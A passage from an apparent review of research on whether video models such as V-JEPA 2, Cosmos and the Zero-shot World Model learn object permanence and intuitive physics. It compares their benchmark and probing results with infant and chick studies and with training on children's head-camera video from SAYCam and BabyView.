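The result is still weak evidence about whether models share infants' expectations. Children do not solve conservation tasks reliably until late childhood, years after they begin to search for hidden toys. A model could misjudge whether the amount of water has changed and still represent the water as continuing to exist. The study also predates the models that now lead on IntPhys 2, such as GPT-6 Astra, so its scores may not reflect what current models can do.

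## What video models retain of an object they can no longer see

A model can choose the right video more often than chance without predicting that a hidden object is still there. Suppose a scene has four videos. Either a ball or nothing goes behind a screen, and when the screen falls there is either a ball or an empty floor. These surprise scores are invented:

| Went behind the screen | Revealed | Event | Surprise score |
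|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Possible | 0.58 |
| Ball | Nothing | Impossible | 0.52 |
| Nothing | Nothing | Possible | 0.50 |
| Nothing | Ball | Impossible | 0.60 |

Comparing each possible video with each impossible one gives four pairs, and the model gets three of them right, or 75%. But after a ball has gone behind the screen, the model's prediction still fits an empty floor better than a ball. Having seen the ball changes the prediction only slightly, though enough for the model to get most of the pairs right.

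A system can match the video models on IntPhys 2 without remembering a hidden object. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) gave networks trained on still images each frame of a video separately. They measured how irregularly a network's representation changed from frame to frame, and counted the more irregular video of a pair as the impossible one. Four such networks were right for 59% to 62% of pairs, compared with 57.5% for V-JEPA 2. Relying on whichever network was most confident gave 93.3%, a surprisingly large jump from four such weak measures.

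Internò and colleagues also compared one network with recordings of brain activity from 16 adults. The network's measure rose when one object went behind a screen and two came out, and so did a brain signal linked to the number of objects a person is tracking. While the object was hidden, the brain signal stayed high but the network's measure fell almost to zero. To find out which of the two a video model resembles, researchers have to examine what it predicts while the object is hidden.

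### Comparing a prediction with two worlds

*Tracking Is Not Permanence*, by Peng Xie and Amr Alanwar, does this for V-JEPA 2. Xie and Alanwar made simple videos of a ball moving in a straight line at constant speed, some with rectangles drifting above it. Partway through, they removed the strip along the ball's path from the model's input. The model still received the rest of the picture, and its predictor filled in the strip.

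The encoder then processed two complete versions of the video. In one, the ball keeps moving, and in the other it vanishes at the moment the strip goes missing. Everything outside the strip is identical. Let p be the prediction for the place where the ball should be, and let b and n be the encoder's representations of that place with the ball and with no ball. The measure is

e = (distance from p to n − distance from p to b) ÷ distance from b to n.

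When e is above zero, the prediction is closer to the world with the ball. Xie and Alanwar counted how many of 60 scenes had e above zero in each successive 0.27-second interval.

A model without memory would not score 50% here, because a gap filled with background looks like a scene with no ball. One control was therefore the same test on videos that never contained a ball. In another control, a ball left the picture just as the strip went missing, to check that the model was not merely responding to having seen a ball somewhere.

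### How quickly V-JEPA 2 loses the ball

The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the prediction was closer to the world with the ball, for the three sizes of V-JEPA 2.

| Ball and model | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 1.60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, smallest | 58 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Moving, mid-sized | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Moving, largest | 98 | 17 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| No ball, mid-sized (control) | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
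| Stationary, smallest | 95 | 25 | 23 | 12 | 18 |
| Stationary, mid-sized | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 | 35 |
| Stationary, largest | 100 | 12 | 27 | 3 | 25 |

All three models lost the moving ball within about 0.3 seconds, whatever the ball's size. From half a second on, the mid-sized model kept a stationary ball in 41% of scenes on average, and the other two in 16% and 13%. A model that just copied the last thing it saw would have scored 97% or more.

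The unseen ball leaves a trace in the model's predictions. On a scale where 0 is the world with no ball and 1 is the world with it, the mid-sized model's prediction for a moving ball was 0.43 after half a second and 0.33 after almost three seconds, compared with about 0.14 when there had never been a ball. A trace like this may help explain why the same model does well on the original IntPhys, though the speckle in those videos could also be a reason.

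Xie and Alanwar also left the strip visible in the last four frames, with the ball in it, so a model that follows objects could fill the gap from both ends. Only the result for the last hidden moment changed, rising from 0% to 15%. They suggest that the predictor mostly fills in a missing region from whatever surrounds it at the same instant.

A further result supports this explanation. V-JEPA 2's original training hid about 90% of the picture, whereas in the main test nearly everything but the strip is visible. Xie and Alanwar therefore hid the region ahead of the ball for the whole clip, along with 90% of the remaining picture, and showed the ball approaching for 2.1 seconds. The mid-sized model now kept the ball for 1.1 seconds in at least 87% of scenes, while the other two still lost it within 0.3 seconds. So the mid-sized model can use the past when most of the picture is hidden, but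 it doesn't when the picture is nearly complete, as it normally is for an infant.

### A ball inside a box

In these tests, part of the picture is missing and no object covers the ball. Xie and Alanwar also used a visible box that closed over the ball, stayed put or moved away, and then opened. After half a second in the box, the model's prediction for the opening was closer to a ball in only 5% of scenes. After longer delays, this figure was at most 2% for a moving box and 17% for a stationary one.

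A probe applied to the encoder's representation of the closed box detected whether there was a ball inside with 91% to 100% accuracy for the whole 3.5 seconds tested. The encoder processes all the frames of a clip together and can draw directly on the ones where the ball goes in, so this is not quite memory. The predictor received the encoder's output, but when Xie and Alanwar applied the same probe to the predictor's own output, it detected the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that.

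They also tested two models that learn differently. VideoMAE, which fills in missing pixels, retained a large ball for 0.3 seconds at best. Cosmos, which predicts the next piece of a video from the earlier ones, retained a ball longer when it was hidden in a stationary box. After 2.1 seconds, in 87% of scenes, it gave a higher probability to a ball being in the box than it did in the control, where a ball had left the picture. When the box moved, it did so in only 23% of scenes. Without that control, Cosmos would have seemed to remember the ball in the moving box too, because having seen any ball raised the probability it gave to one appearing.

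### Retention times in models, infants and chicks

V-JEPA 2's 0.3 seconds is much shorter than the three seconds for which five-month-olds had to remember the box in the drawbridge experiment, or the two minutes for which chicks searched, but the tasks favoured the animals. The clips in Xie and Alanwar's test last just over four seconds, and the model carries nothing over from one clip to the next, so it could not retain an object for minutes. It saw the ball for about half a second before the main test, whereas the chicks had lived with their object for days. The box in the drawbridge experiment also stood still, so the stationary ball is a fairer comparison with that experiment.

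The measures also differ in how strong a memory they require. Munakata and colleagues argued that a weak memory might be enough to make an infant look longer, and V-JEPA 2's weak trace lasts for more than three seconds. Xie and Alanwar count a scene only if the trace is strong enough to bring the prediction closer to the ball than to the background.

V-JEPA 2 differs more clearly from infants and chicks when a box carries the hidden ball. Infants of two and a half months expect an object to move with its container, and chicks found an object that a sliding screen had carried away. V-JEPA 2 failed when the ball had been in the box for only half a second, so a short memory span is not enough to explain the failure.

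### Training a model to retain the ball

A small amount of extra training changed the result. Xie and Alanwar kept the mid-sized model's encoder unchanged and trained its predictor for 3,000 steps on artificial scenes, many of which showed a ball going into a box that later opened. The prediction was then closer to a ball in every test scene, even after almost three seconds, but in almost none of the controls.

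This success is not very surprising, because the training scenes came from the same program as the test scenes, but the model also scored 85% to 97% with backgrounds from natural video. But it had not learned to revise its prediction well. When the end of the clip showed that the strip was empty, the model still filled the gap with a ball in at least 65% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds.

The same training raised the model's score on the original IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. Learning about hidden objects may not have caused the improvement, however. Xie and Alanwar also tried three other kinds of training scene without the container exercise. The table gives percentages.

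| Extra training | IntPhys score | Keeps a moving ball for 1.1 s | Keeps a ball in a closed box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 3 | At most 17 |
| Containers | 93.3 | – | 100 |
| Moving objects | 94.3 | 88 | At most 30 |
| Objects that never move | 93.8 | 18 | At most 30 |
| Objects that jump in every frame | 88.7 | 58 | At most 30 |

Training without containers raised the score as much as training with them. Even training on scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame added 4.5 points, probably because the model adapted to artificial-looking video. The order of the last three rows depends on the scoring rule. When Xie and Alanwar used the smallest error over several context lengths, as Garrido and colleagues had, the model trained on jumping objects did about as well as the one trained on objects that never moved.

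The most extreme mismatch came from training on real hands. Xie and Alanwar edited film of hands closing and reopening to add a coin to the open palm. At first, the trained model predicted a coin in the reopened hand even when the coin was gone before the hand closed. After they added examples of this case and trained the encoder too, the model got both cases right on film it had not trained on, but that film had only eight events. Two versions of this model scored 27% and 31% on IntPhys, far below chance.

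These experiments used the unrepaired videos, so some of the gains on IntPhys may reflect better detection of speckle. A higher IntPhys score is therefore not evidence that a model has become better at retaining hidden objects. The container training made no difference on IntPhys 2, where scores afterwards were between 51% and 54%.

These results do not show that latent prediction is the wrong way to learn object permanence. Xie and Alanwar continued training the smallest model on ordinary video, hiding blocks of the picture much as in its original training, and it then retained a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. They do not know which difference from the original training was responsible, and these models still did not retain a stationary ball.

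Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that they tested the predictors of only one family of models in detail, mostly on scenes from a single program, and never on film of one real object hiding another. They also had no model with a built-in memory to show what a perfect result looks like. The mid-sized model scored 70% under their version of Garrido and colleagues' scoring rule, well below published scores for V-JEPA models, and they cannot explain why the smallest and largest models do so badly on IntPhys. On real film of magic tricks, V-JEPA 2's error followed the amount of movement, not the moments that viewers had found surprising.

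### Where physical information sits in a video model

A video encoder has dozens of layers, and a probe may detect something in one that it can't detect in another. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder. In the early layers, the probes could barely distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos. Their accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the encoder, peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. Probes could first read a ball's direction of movement at the same depth where accuracy jumped, but they could read its speed much earlier.

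Some components in these layers combine information from neighbouring places and moments. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed the combining across moments, the IntPhys probe's accuracy fell from 78% to 52%, while accuracy at recognising still photographs fell only from 34% to 30%. The probe therefore depends on what the model computes about change over time.

It is less clear that the probe detects physics. Another probe, for detecting videos with their frames out of order, improved at the same depth. The IntPhys probe could also be responding to the change in background speckle. The results on direction come from other videos, so this problem does not affect them. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* found that, on IntPhys 2 and another set of matched videos, probes generally worked best from the middle of a network onwards. That study sampled only four depths, so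 it could easily have missed a jump a third of the way through.

Joseph and colleagues conclude that V-JEPA 2 contains nothing like a physics engine with a short list of each object's properties. They found a single ball's direction spread over 40 to 50 independent features, and they had to change dozens of these together to alter the direction a probe read. This is good evidence against a short list. They also found that the features separating possible from impossible videos barely overlap with those for direction. This is weaker evidence for their conclusion, because ADEPT, which has a physics engine, also keeps an object's motion separate from the surprise it calculates.

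Reading information from a network does not show that the network uses it. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, tried to show that VideoMAE does use such information by changing its internal activity. Alam trained a probe at the fifth layer to recognise impossible videos, then added the pattern the probe detects to the network's activity. This changed the probe's classification of every video that was not already in the target class.

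But this had to happen if the added pattern was strong enough, because the pattern came from the same probe that was used to measure its effect. Alam also found that adding the pattern after the fifth layer had no effect, and took this as a sign that the relevant information becomes available at the fifth layer. A change made later in the network cannot affect an earlier layer, so this result was also guaranteed. A better test would check whether the change alters the pixels that VideoMAE fills in, which Alam suggests as a next step.

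Probes can also exaggerate how much information a model contains beyond what appears in its output. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, studied networks that generate human movements from text. At first, the networks' internal layers seemed to contain information about balance that was missing from their current estimate of the movement. Once Ghorbani tuned the probes equally well for the layers and the estimate, adding information from a layer to the estimate barely improved predictions about balance.

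Ghorbani also found that the compressed video used by the generator Wan 2.1 contains information about plausibility that simple probes miss but that becomes readable after one fixed transformation. This weakens the earlier argument that such information appears only once the generator has processed the video. Xie and Alanwar's comparison is more reliable because they used the encoder's own probe on the predictor's output. They also found that a new probe trained on that output could tell the ball scenes from the controls almost perfectly. Information about the ball therefore does reach the predictor's output, but not as a representation of a ball in the right place.

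### Generated worlds that stop when the camera turns away

Video generators face a harder version of this problem, because things may change while they are out of view. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested whether generators could start a process, such as a match burning or water filling a glass, then hide it and show it again correctly. Some prompts asked for cardboard in front of the camera or for the lights to go out, and other tests turned the camera away. The best generators, Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, produced a correct continuation less than 10% of the time. In a comparison across these two, the process continued in 85% of videos when it stayed in view, but in only 17% when something interrupted the view.

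Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, tested 23 video generators with a moving camera. In one scene, a cat starts on the floor, and the prompt describes it jumping onto the bed. The camera turns away and comes back, by which time the cat should be on the bed. The generators tended to show objects as they were before the camera turned away, and sometimes lost or duplicated them. They did worse with objects that changed without moving elsewhere, such as by folding or tipping over, than with objects that changed location.

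Only 2,073 of the 9,600 videos could count towards this result, because in the others the object never properly left the view and returned. Some generators with very clear pictures rarely moved the camera far enough to be tested. Lu and colleagues found that a larger version of one generator scored slightly lower than a smaller one on the state of returning objects (0.62 compared with 0.66). But these scores come from the 18% and 14% of the two versions' videos that qualified, respectively, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of size.

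In both studies, a language model that takes in video judged the results. *World Observer* (2026) objects that such a model can tell whether a returning object looks natural, but not whether it is where its unseen movement should have taken it. Lu and colleagues checked their model's judgments against those of people, who favoured the opposite video in only 8 of 136 comparisons about the state of returning objects. Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, attributes part of the problem to the software that runs video models, which deletes their working data between requests. That could explain why a scene changes when a user returns to it in a later request, but not why an object changes within a clip generated in a single request.

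These tests also require more than object permanence, since an infant could expect a hidden match to go on existing without expecting it to burn down. But a generator that loses or duplicates a cat when the camera turns away fails at object permanence too.

Some engineers now track hidden objects separately from the video model. *Programmable World Model* (2026) uses a small engine to update the state of the world and the video model to draw it. *WorldRuler* (2026) also stores the state of each object and applies explicit rules to it. *World Observer* instead generates a panoramic video alongside the ordinary one, so that things outside the camera's view remain visible in the panorama. In the first two systems, as in ADEPT, persistence is built in rather than learned from video.

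## Models trained on what a child's head camera records

According to learning theories, a baby's own experience is enough to teach her how objects behave. A model trained on internet video can't test this, even with two million clips, because the clips are filmed and framed more carefully than what a baby sees. Her view blurs when she turns her head, and someone's sleeve may block it just as a spoon falls. Some nativists argue that such input is too poor and noisy to learn from. A network that learned object permanence from a child's own view would be evidence against this.

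### SAYCam and BabyView

Researchers record a child's view with a small camera fixed to her head. *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) introduced 472 hours of such video from three children, who wore the camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. If a child was awake for ten hours a day, the camera recorded less than 3% of her waking time.

In *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) point out several weaknesses of SAYCam. The video is low-resolution, every frame has the time printed on it, and the camera's narrow vertical view often misses the child's hands. All three children were also the first-born of academic parents.

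BabyView was meant to improve on earlier head-camera recordings. Its 868 hours of video come from 31 families, with 34 children according to a later count. The camera is mounted on a safety helmet, and its view is tall enough to include both an adult's face and the toy in the child's hands. Its motion sensors record how the child's head moves. But parents decide when to record, they leave out bath time, and 24 of the 31 families have a parent with a graduate degree.

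The table converts the hours into days of experience, at ten waking hours a day.

| Video | Hours | Equivalent experience |
|---|---|---|
| One BabyView child | 132 | 13 days |
| The SAYCam child with the most video | 194 | 19 days |
| SAYCam | 472 | 47 days |
| BabyView | 868 | 87 days |
| V-JEPA 2's training video | 1,730,000 | 474 years |

Infants as young as two and a half months have passed tests with hidden objects. On the same assumption, they have been awake for about 760 hours by that age, and probably less, since newborns sleep more. BabyView therefore has roughly the right amount of video for a comparison with young infants, while V-JEPA 2 was trained on several lifetimes of video.

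Most of the children, though, are too old to show what infants see before they form their first expectations about objects. Infants have shown expectations about hidden objects, solidity and some kinds of support by six months. SAYCam starts at that age, and the average BabyView child was ten months old when her family joined. According to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), Caitlin Fausey and colleagues found in 143 hours of head-camera video that infants' views shift from faces to hands as they grow. Video from toddlers may therefore show more handling of objects than a three-month-old has seen.

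Recordings from younger infants exist. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) uses head-camera video from 100 infants, the youngest three weeks old. A model trained only on video from infants' first few months would be a fairer test, although each family was asked for only six to eight hours.

Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026), in *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, object that collections such as SAYCam and BabyView capture only "thin slices" of a child's life. They recorded 15 homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days, starting when the child was a newborn or not yet born. Their total of 1.18 million hours counts every device separately. The cameras are fixed in the rooms, so they don't show what the baby sees. In their first analysis, which covers speech, short samples missed the vocabulary particular to each household. Short samples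 of what children see might also miss things, such as a favourite toy that keeps rolling under the same sofa.

### V-JEPA trained on SAYCam

Su and colleagues trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys 2, the realistic test in which each movement is possible in one video and impossible in another. They compared this model with three others to separate the effects of the amount of video, its source and how the model learns.

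| Model | Training video | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of tutorials | 54% |
| VideoMAE (predicts pixels) | SAYCam | 53% |

All four scores are within the range that guessing usually gives on this test. Bordes and colleagues got 57.5% from V-JEPA 2 with the best settings, which is still far below people's score.

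SAYCam's 472 hours are about 0.03% of the 1.73 million hours of video used for V-JEPA 2, not 0.01% as Su and colleagues state. The error makes little difference to their argument. They argue that visual data alone may not be enough, because neither a child's viewpoint nor thousands of times more video got a model much above chance. They suggest that children learn physics partly by relating their own movements to what they see. They recommend training on first-person video paired with data from other senses and a record of the wearer's actions, and also changing how the models work.

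They may be right, but this experiment gives their claim little support. When every model scores close to chance, the test can't show which kind of video is better. A child's view might teach a model a good deal about objects, but not enough to do well on IntPhys 2. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that SAYCam contains far less than a child sees.

The SAYCam model also had very little training. According to *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, it had processed about 467,000 clips, about 260 hours of video, which is less than one pass through the collection. The largest original V-JEPA had processed almost 600 times as many clips. Xu and Cai's own BabyView model had processed about six times as many clips as the SAYCam model, but it reached only the mid-50s on the original IntPhys.

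Networks that learn from still images also have trouble learning from head-camera video. Long and colleagues trained one called DINOv2 on frames from SAYCam and BabyView, then used a probe to test how well it could sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. It scored 52.5% after training on SAYCam, 53.3% after training on SAYCam and all of BabyView, and 77.6% after training on ImageNet's pictures.

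Long and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that the network would need more than ten million hours of head-camera video to match people. At ten hours a day, that is over 2,700 years. Training on adults' head-camera video worked little better than training on children's, at 54.4%, so the difficulty isn't specific to children's video. Babies can't sort photographs into a thousand categories either, but the result suggests that methods developed on carefully chosen pictures may be bad at learning from everyday life.

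### One frame and a tenth of the next

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, changed the learning method and kept the child's video. Their Zero-shot World Model, or ZWM, learns from pairs of frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. The network sees all of the first frame and a random tenth of the second, in patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and predicts the pixels of the rest:

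predicted frame 2 = Ψ(all of frame 1, 10% of frame 2)

Here Ψ is the network. The few visible patches of the second frame don't show enough of what things look like, so the network has to get that from the first frame, but they do show where some things have moved. For example, if a child pushes a cup across a table, one visible patch might contain part of the cup's rim in its new position. To fill in the rest of the second frame, the network has to infer that the whole cup moved with the rim and the table stayed still.

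This lets researchers test what the trained network predicts will happen if something moves, by putting a patch in a new place and looking at the output. "Zero-shot" means that the test needs no further training or labelled examples.

Finding the edges of an object works like this. Take an ordinary photograph of a mug on a table:

1. A program copies a patch of the mug into the otherwise empty second frame, about 30 pixels from where it was. It also copies in the corners of the photograph unchanged, which tells the network that the camera has not moved.
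2. The network predicts the rest of the second frame. If it has learned that a mug moves in one piece, it draws the whole mug in the new place and leaves the table alone.
3. The program works out which pixels moved between the photograph and the prediction, and marks them as belonging to the mug.
4. It repeats this for eight directions and combines the results.

Step 3 uses another query of the same kind. To follow a single point, the program adds a white dot to the first frame and runs the network with and without the dot. The place where the two predictions differ most is the network's estimate of where the point went. Researchers call this movement of points from frame to frame optical flow. The program also uses it to estimate depth from the views of two side-by-side cameras, because nearer points shift more between the two views.

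Kellman and Spelke's four-month-olds had to see a partly hidden rod move before they treated its visible ends as parts of one object. The mug in the photograph never moves, but ZWM can simulate its movement and so apply what it has learned about moving things to a still scene. The benchmark for this task, SpelkeBench, defines an object as a distinct, bounded thing, whatever its name or use.

### What it learned from children's video

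The next table shows how ZWM and V-JEPA 2 performed after training on BabyView and on other video. The segmentation column measures how well the model outlined objects. The score is the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover together, so 1 is perfect. In the depth test, the model judged which of two points was further away, and guessing would give 50%.

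| Model | Training video | Segmentation | Depth | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZWM, larger version | About 7,000 hours of varied video | 0.61 | 96% | 100% |
| ZWM, larger version | BabyView | 0.50 | 89% | 95% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Internet video | 0.25 | 47% | 96% |
| V-JEPA 2 | BabyView | 0.37 | 68% | 37% |

For comparison, SAM 2, which learned from huge numbers of outlines checked or drawn by people, scored 0.62 on segmentation. Aw and colleagues also trained ZWM on 132 hours of video from a single child, aged 9 to 30 months, and it did about as well on most tasks as the model trained on all the children. It still did so when trained on the video in a single pass, roughly in the order it was recorded. Networks often forget what they learned earlier when their training data arrive in order, so this result gives some support to the idea that children learn this way.

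The physics test consists of 100 pairs of real photographs in which a hand does something to one or two objects on a table. The model sees the scene before the hand moves, a patch showing where the hand ends up, and some patches from the border. It then predicts the rest. There are five kinds of event:

- A hand moves one part of an object, and the whole object moves.
- A hand removes a support, and the object on top falls.
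- A hand moves the lower of two stacked objects, and the upper one goes with it.
- A hand pushes one object into another, and the second one moves.
- A hand moves one object, and another that it isn't touching stays still.

The first tests cohesion, the next two test support, and the last two test something close to the contact principle. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the scene before the hand moved. The two sizes of ZWM trained on BabyView scored between 94% and 99%, depending on the size and how the researchers measured closeness.

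That rule is lenient because the hand and arm move too, so a model that moved only the arm might sometimes get credit. Aw and colleagues therefore also measured the movement of the handled object. The larger model's prediction was within 50% of the true movement in 91% of cases overall, but in only 83% or 84% of the support cases. So the model usually moves the right object in about the right way, though less precisely than the headline score suggests.

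The test does not cover object permanence, continuity or solidity, and it contains no impossible events. Aw and colleagues considered including object permanence but decided that such tests mostly measure memory, so a failure would be hard to interpret. They wanted to test whether the model understood what objects do to each other, without making it remember anything. That makes sense for their purposes, but infants seem to keep track of objects out of sight at a few months old. ZWM in its present form couldn't do this, because it receives only two frames, less than half a second apart. If a ball is already behind a screen in the first frame, nothing in the input shows that the ball is there.

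A smaller, informal test resembles Kotovsky and Baillargeon's experiments with the rolling cylinder. In 12 scenes with no hand, the researchers moved a heavy-looking object, such as a brick or a dumbbell, into a light one, or the other way round. The model predicted that the light object would move when hit and the heavy one would not. Aw and colleagues call this preliminary because they judged the pictures by eye and ran each scene only once.

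### Why V-JEPA 2 did worse on the same video

V-JEPA 2 passed the physics test after training on internet video but failed it after training on BabyView. The BabyView version scored 37%, which means its predictions were usually closer to the scene before the hand had moved. The test's format can't fully explain the failure, because the internet-trained version passed the same test. The BabyView version had also learned something, since a probe could use its representations to sort clips into 400 kinds of activity with 54% accuracy.

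ZWM learned to predict cohesion, support and simple pushes from children's video alone, so the video contained enough information for at least these kinds of event. This changes how one should read the experiment by Su and colleagues, who used a V-JEPA model and suspected that visual data might not be enough. For these events, V-JEPA 2 failed to extract the information that the video contained.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. Aw and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 with its default settings, which Meta had chosen for far more video, and a version tuned for BabyView might do better. ZWM also had the advantage of being tested with questions designed around how it works, while the researchers tested V-JEPA 2 on segmentation and depth by looking for patches with similar representations. V-JEPA 2 improved on those two tasks when it trained on BabyView, so children's video isn't worse for it in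 every way.

To see how much the questions helped, the researchers also tested ZWM by matching patches. The smaller version's segmentation score dropped from 0.50 to 0.42 and its depth score from 94% to 87%, which still beat V-JEPA 2's 0.37 and 68%. But a BabyView-trained version of DINOv3, a later relative of DINOv2, did better on segmentation, scoring 0.48. ZWM's lead therefore comes partly from what it learned and partly from the questions used to test it.

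Leaving the first frame whole during training also mattered. When the researchers hid 90% of both frames instead of only the second, the depth score fell from 94% to 72%. A model given the whole first frame can learn mainly from what changed, which seems to be much of the reason children's video is usable for training.

### The order in which abilities appear

Aw and colleagues tested the smaller ZWM at nine points during training to see when each ability appeared. The table shows how much waking experience, again at ten hours a day, the model needed to make half and four-fifths of its eventual improvement. A full training run amounts to about 95 days.

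| Ability | Half the improvement | Four-fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 3 days | 4 days |
| Optical flow | 3 days | 17 days |
| Physics | 5 days | 8 days |
| Segmentation | 12 days | 66 days |

Depth comes first and segmentation last by either measure, but the order of physics and optical flow depends on the measure. The 17-day estimate for optical flow is also very uncertain, with a range of about 5 to 60 days.

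The model was nearly as good at physics as it would ever get while it was still poor at outlining objects, but the two tests differ too much for this order to count against Spelke's argument that children must pick out objects before they can learn how objects behave. Segmentation requires exact outlines in cluttered photographs, whereas a model can get full marks on the physics test with a rough prediction about a hand and one or two objects. A model could locate a cup roughly long before it can trace the handle. Aw and colleagues warn that the order partly reflects how hard each test is, and they call for matched tests that both children and models can take.

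### Is this evidence against core knowledge?

Aw and colleagues present ZWM as a form of architectural nativism, in which the network's design, its learning rule and the programs that query it are built in, while all its knowledge of the world comes from video. They suggest that evolution could have supplied the query programs as fixed brain circuits, since the programs are short enough to fit in a genome. They think this challenges theories that infants start out with extensive knowledge of objects.

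The model does weaken one argument for such theories, that a learner must already have a way to pick out objects. Unlike PLATO, ZWM starts with only pixels. It learns which of them move together because this helps it predict the next frame, and it learns this from the messy video that a child's head camera records.

But the questioning programs contain content as well as machinery. The segmentation program moves a patch and counts whatever moves with it as a single object, which is very nearly Spelke's cohesion principle written as a procedure. The network learned that the handle goes with the mug, but the researchers supplied the idea that things which move together make up an object. A core-knowledge theorist could fairly call that idea innate. Aw and colleagues reply that any way of reading a network involves instructions of this kind, including the patch matching they used for V-JEPA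 2. This is true, but it also means their model doesn't fall neatly on either side of the distinction between machinery and content.

The bigger limitation is that ZWM's results don't bear on the best evidence for core knowledge, which comes from newly hatched chicks and newborn infants. They show that cohesion can be learned from a few hundred hours of toddlers' head-camera video, but not that infants learn it that way.

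### Do infants learn by watching or by acting?

ZWM and V-JEPA 2 learn from video without acting, and Rhodri Cusack and colleagues argued in 2024 that young infants do much the same. Brain imaging suggests that a human baby's brain is relatively mature at birth, so they doubted that babies are helpless because their brains are unfinished. They compared infancy to training a foundation model, a large network that first learns general patterns from a mass of data and only later learns particular tasks. They thought that a baby spends the early months building representations that are "not yet connected to outputs", which help her learn new skills faster once she starts to crawl and grasp.

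In *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents*, Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025) reject the idea that babies start out only taking in patterns. If babies did, passive video would be a reasonable stand-in for the first months of life. But newborns already learn what follows from their own actions. Within weeks, babies cry in ways that bring an adult, and between two and five months they start making sounds to get an answer. By three months, a baby's experience of acting changes what she expects other people to do.

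They also point to differences between children. Babies reach milestones such as walking months apart, depending partly on how their families care for them, and those who walk earlier tend to talk earlier. If a long period of watching made later learning easier, as Cusack and colleagues propose, early walkers should instead have more trouble with some later learning. This evidence isn't decisive, since some children may develop faster all round.

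Most of these examples are about people, though. A baby who cries for attention learns a lot about her parents, but very little about whether a ball can pass through a wall. Wood's chicks had no parent and no solid objects to handle, yet they still searched for a hidden object. This suggests that object permanence doesn't depend on being taught or on picking things up, though the chicks may still have learned actively, since they could walk around and choose where to look. Human infants also pass some looking tests before they can reach for anything.

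Acting can help a learner in two ways, and head-camera video preserves one of them, the child's choice of what to look at. That choice seems to help even a machine learn. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) trained networks on head-camera video cropped around the places where toddlers had looked, compared them with networks trained on random crops, and concluded that the toddlers' gaze helped. Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, makes the same point about how toddlers learn words, saying that "our actions and interactions help create the right information to learn from" (Oppenheimer 2026, in *Baby Geniuses*).

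The video leaves out what the child knows about her own movements. When the room swings to the left, a baby can tell that she has turned her head, because her brain sent the command and her inner ear sensed the turn. A network receives only images in which everything has moved. The programs that query ZWM avoid this ambiguity by holding the corners of the picture still, but during training the network has to infer whether the camera or the object moved.

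BabyView's motion sensors record the child's head movements, so researchers could test how much this matters by training the same network on the same video with and without that record. If the record helped the network keep track of things that leave the picture when the child turns away, that would be better evidence for Su and colleagues' view than the results from IntPhys 2.
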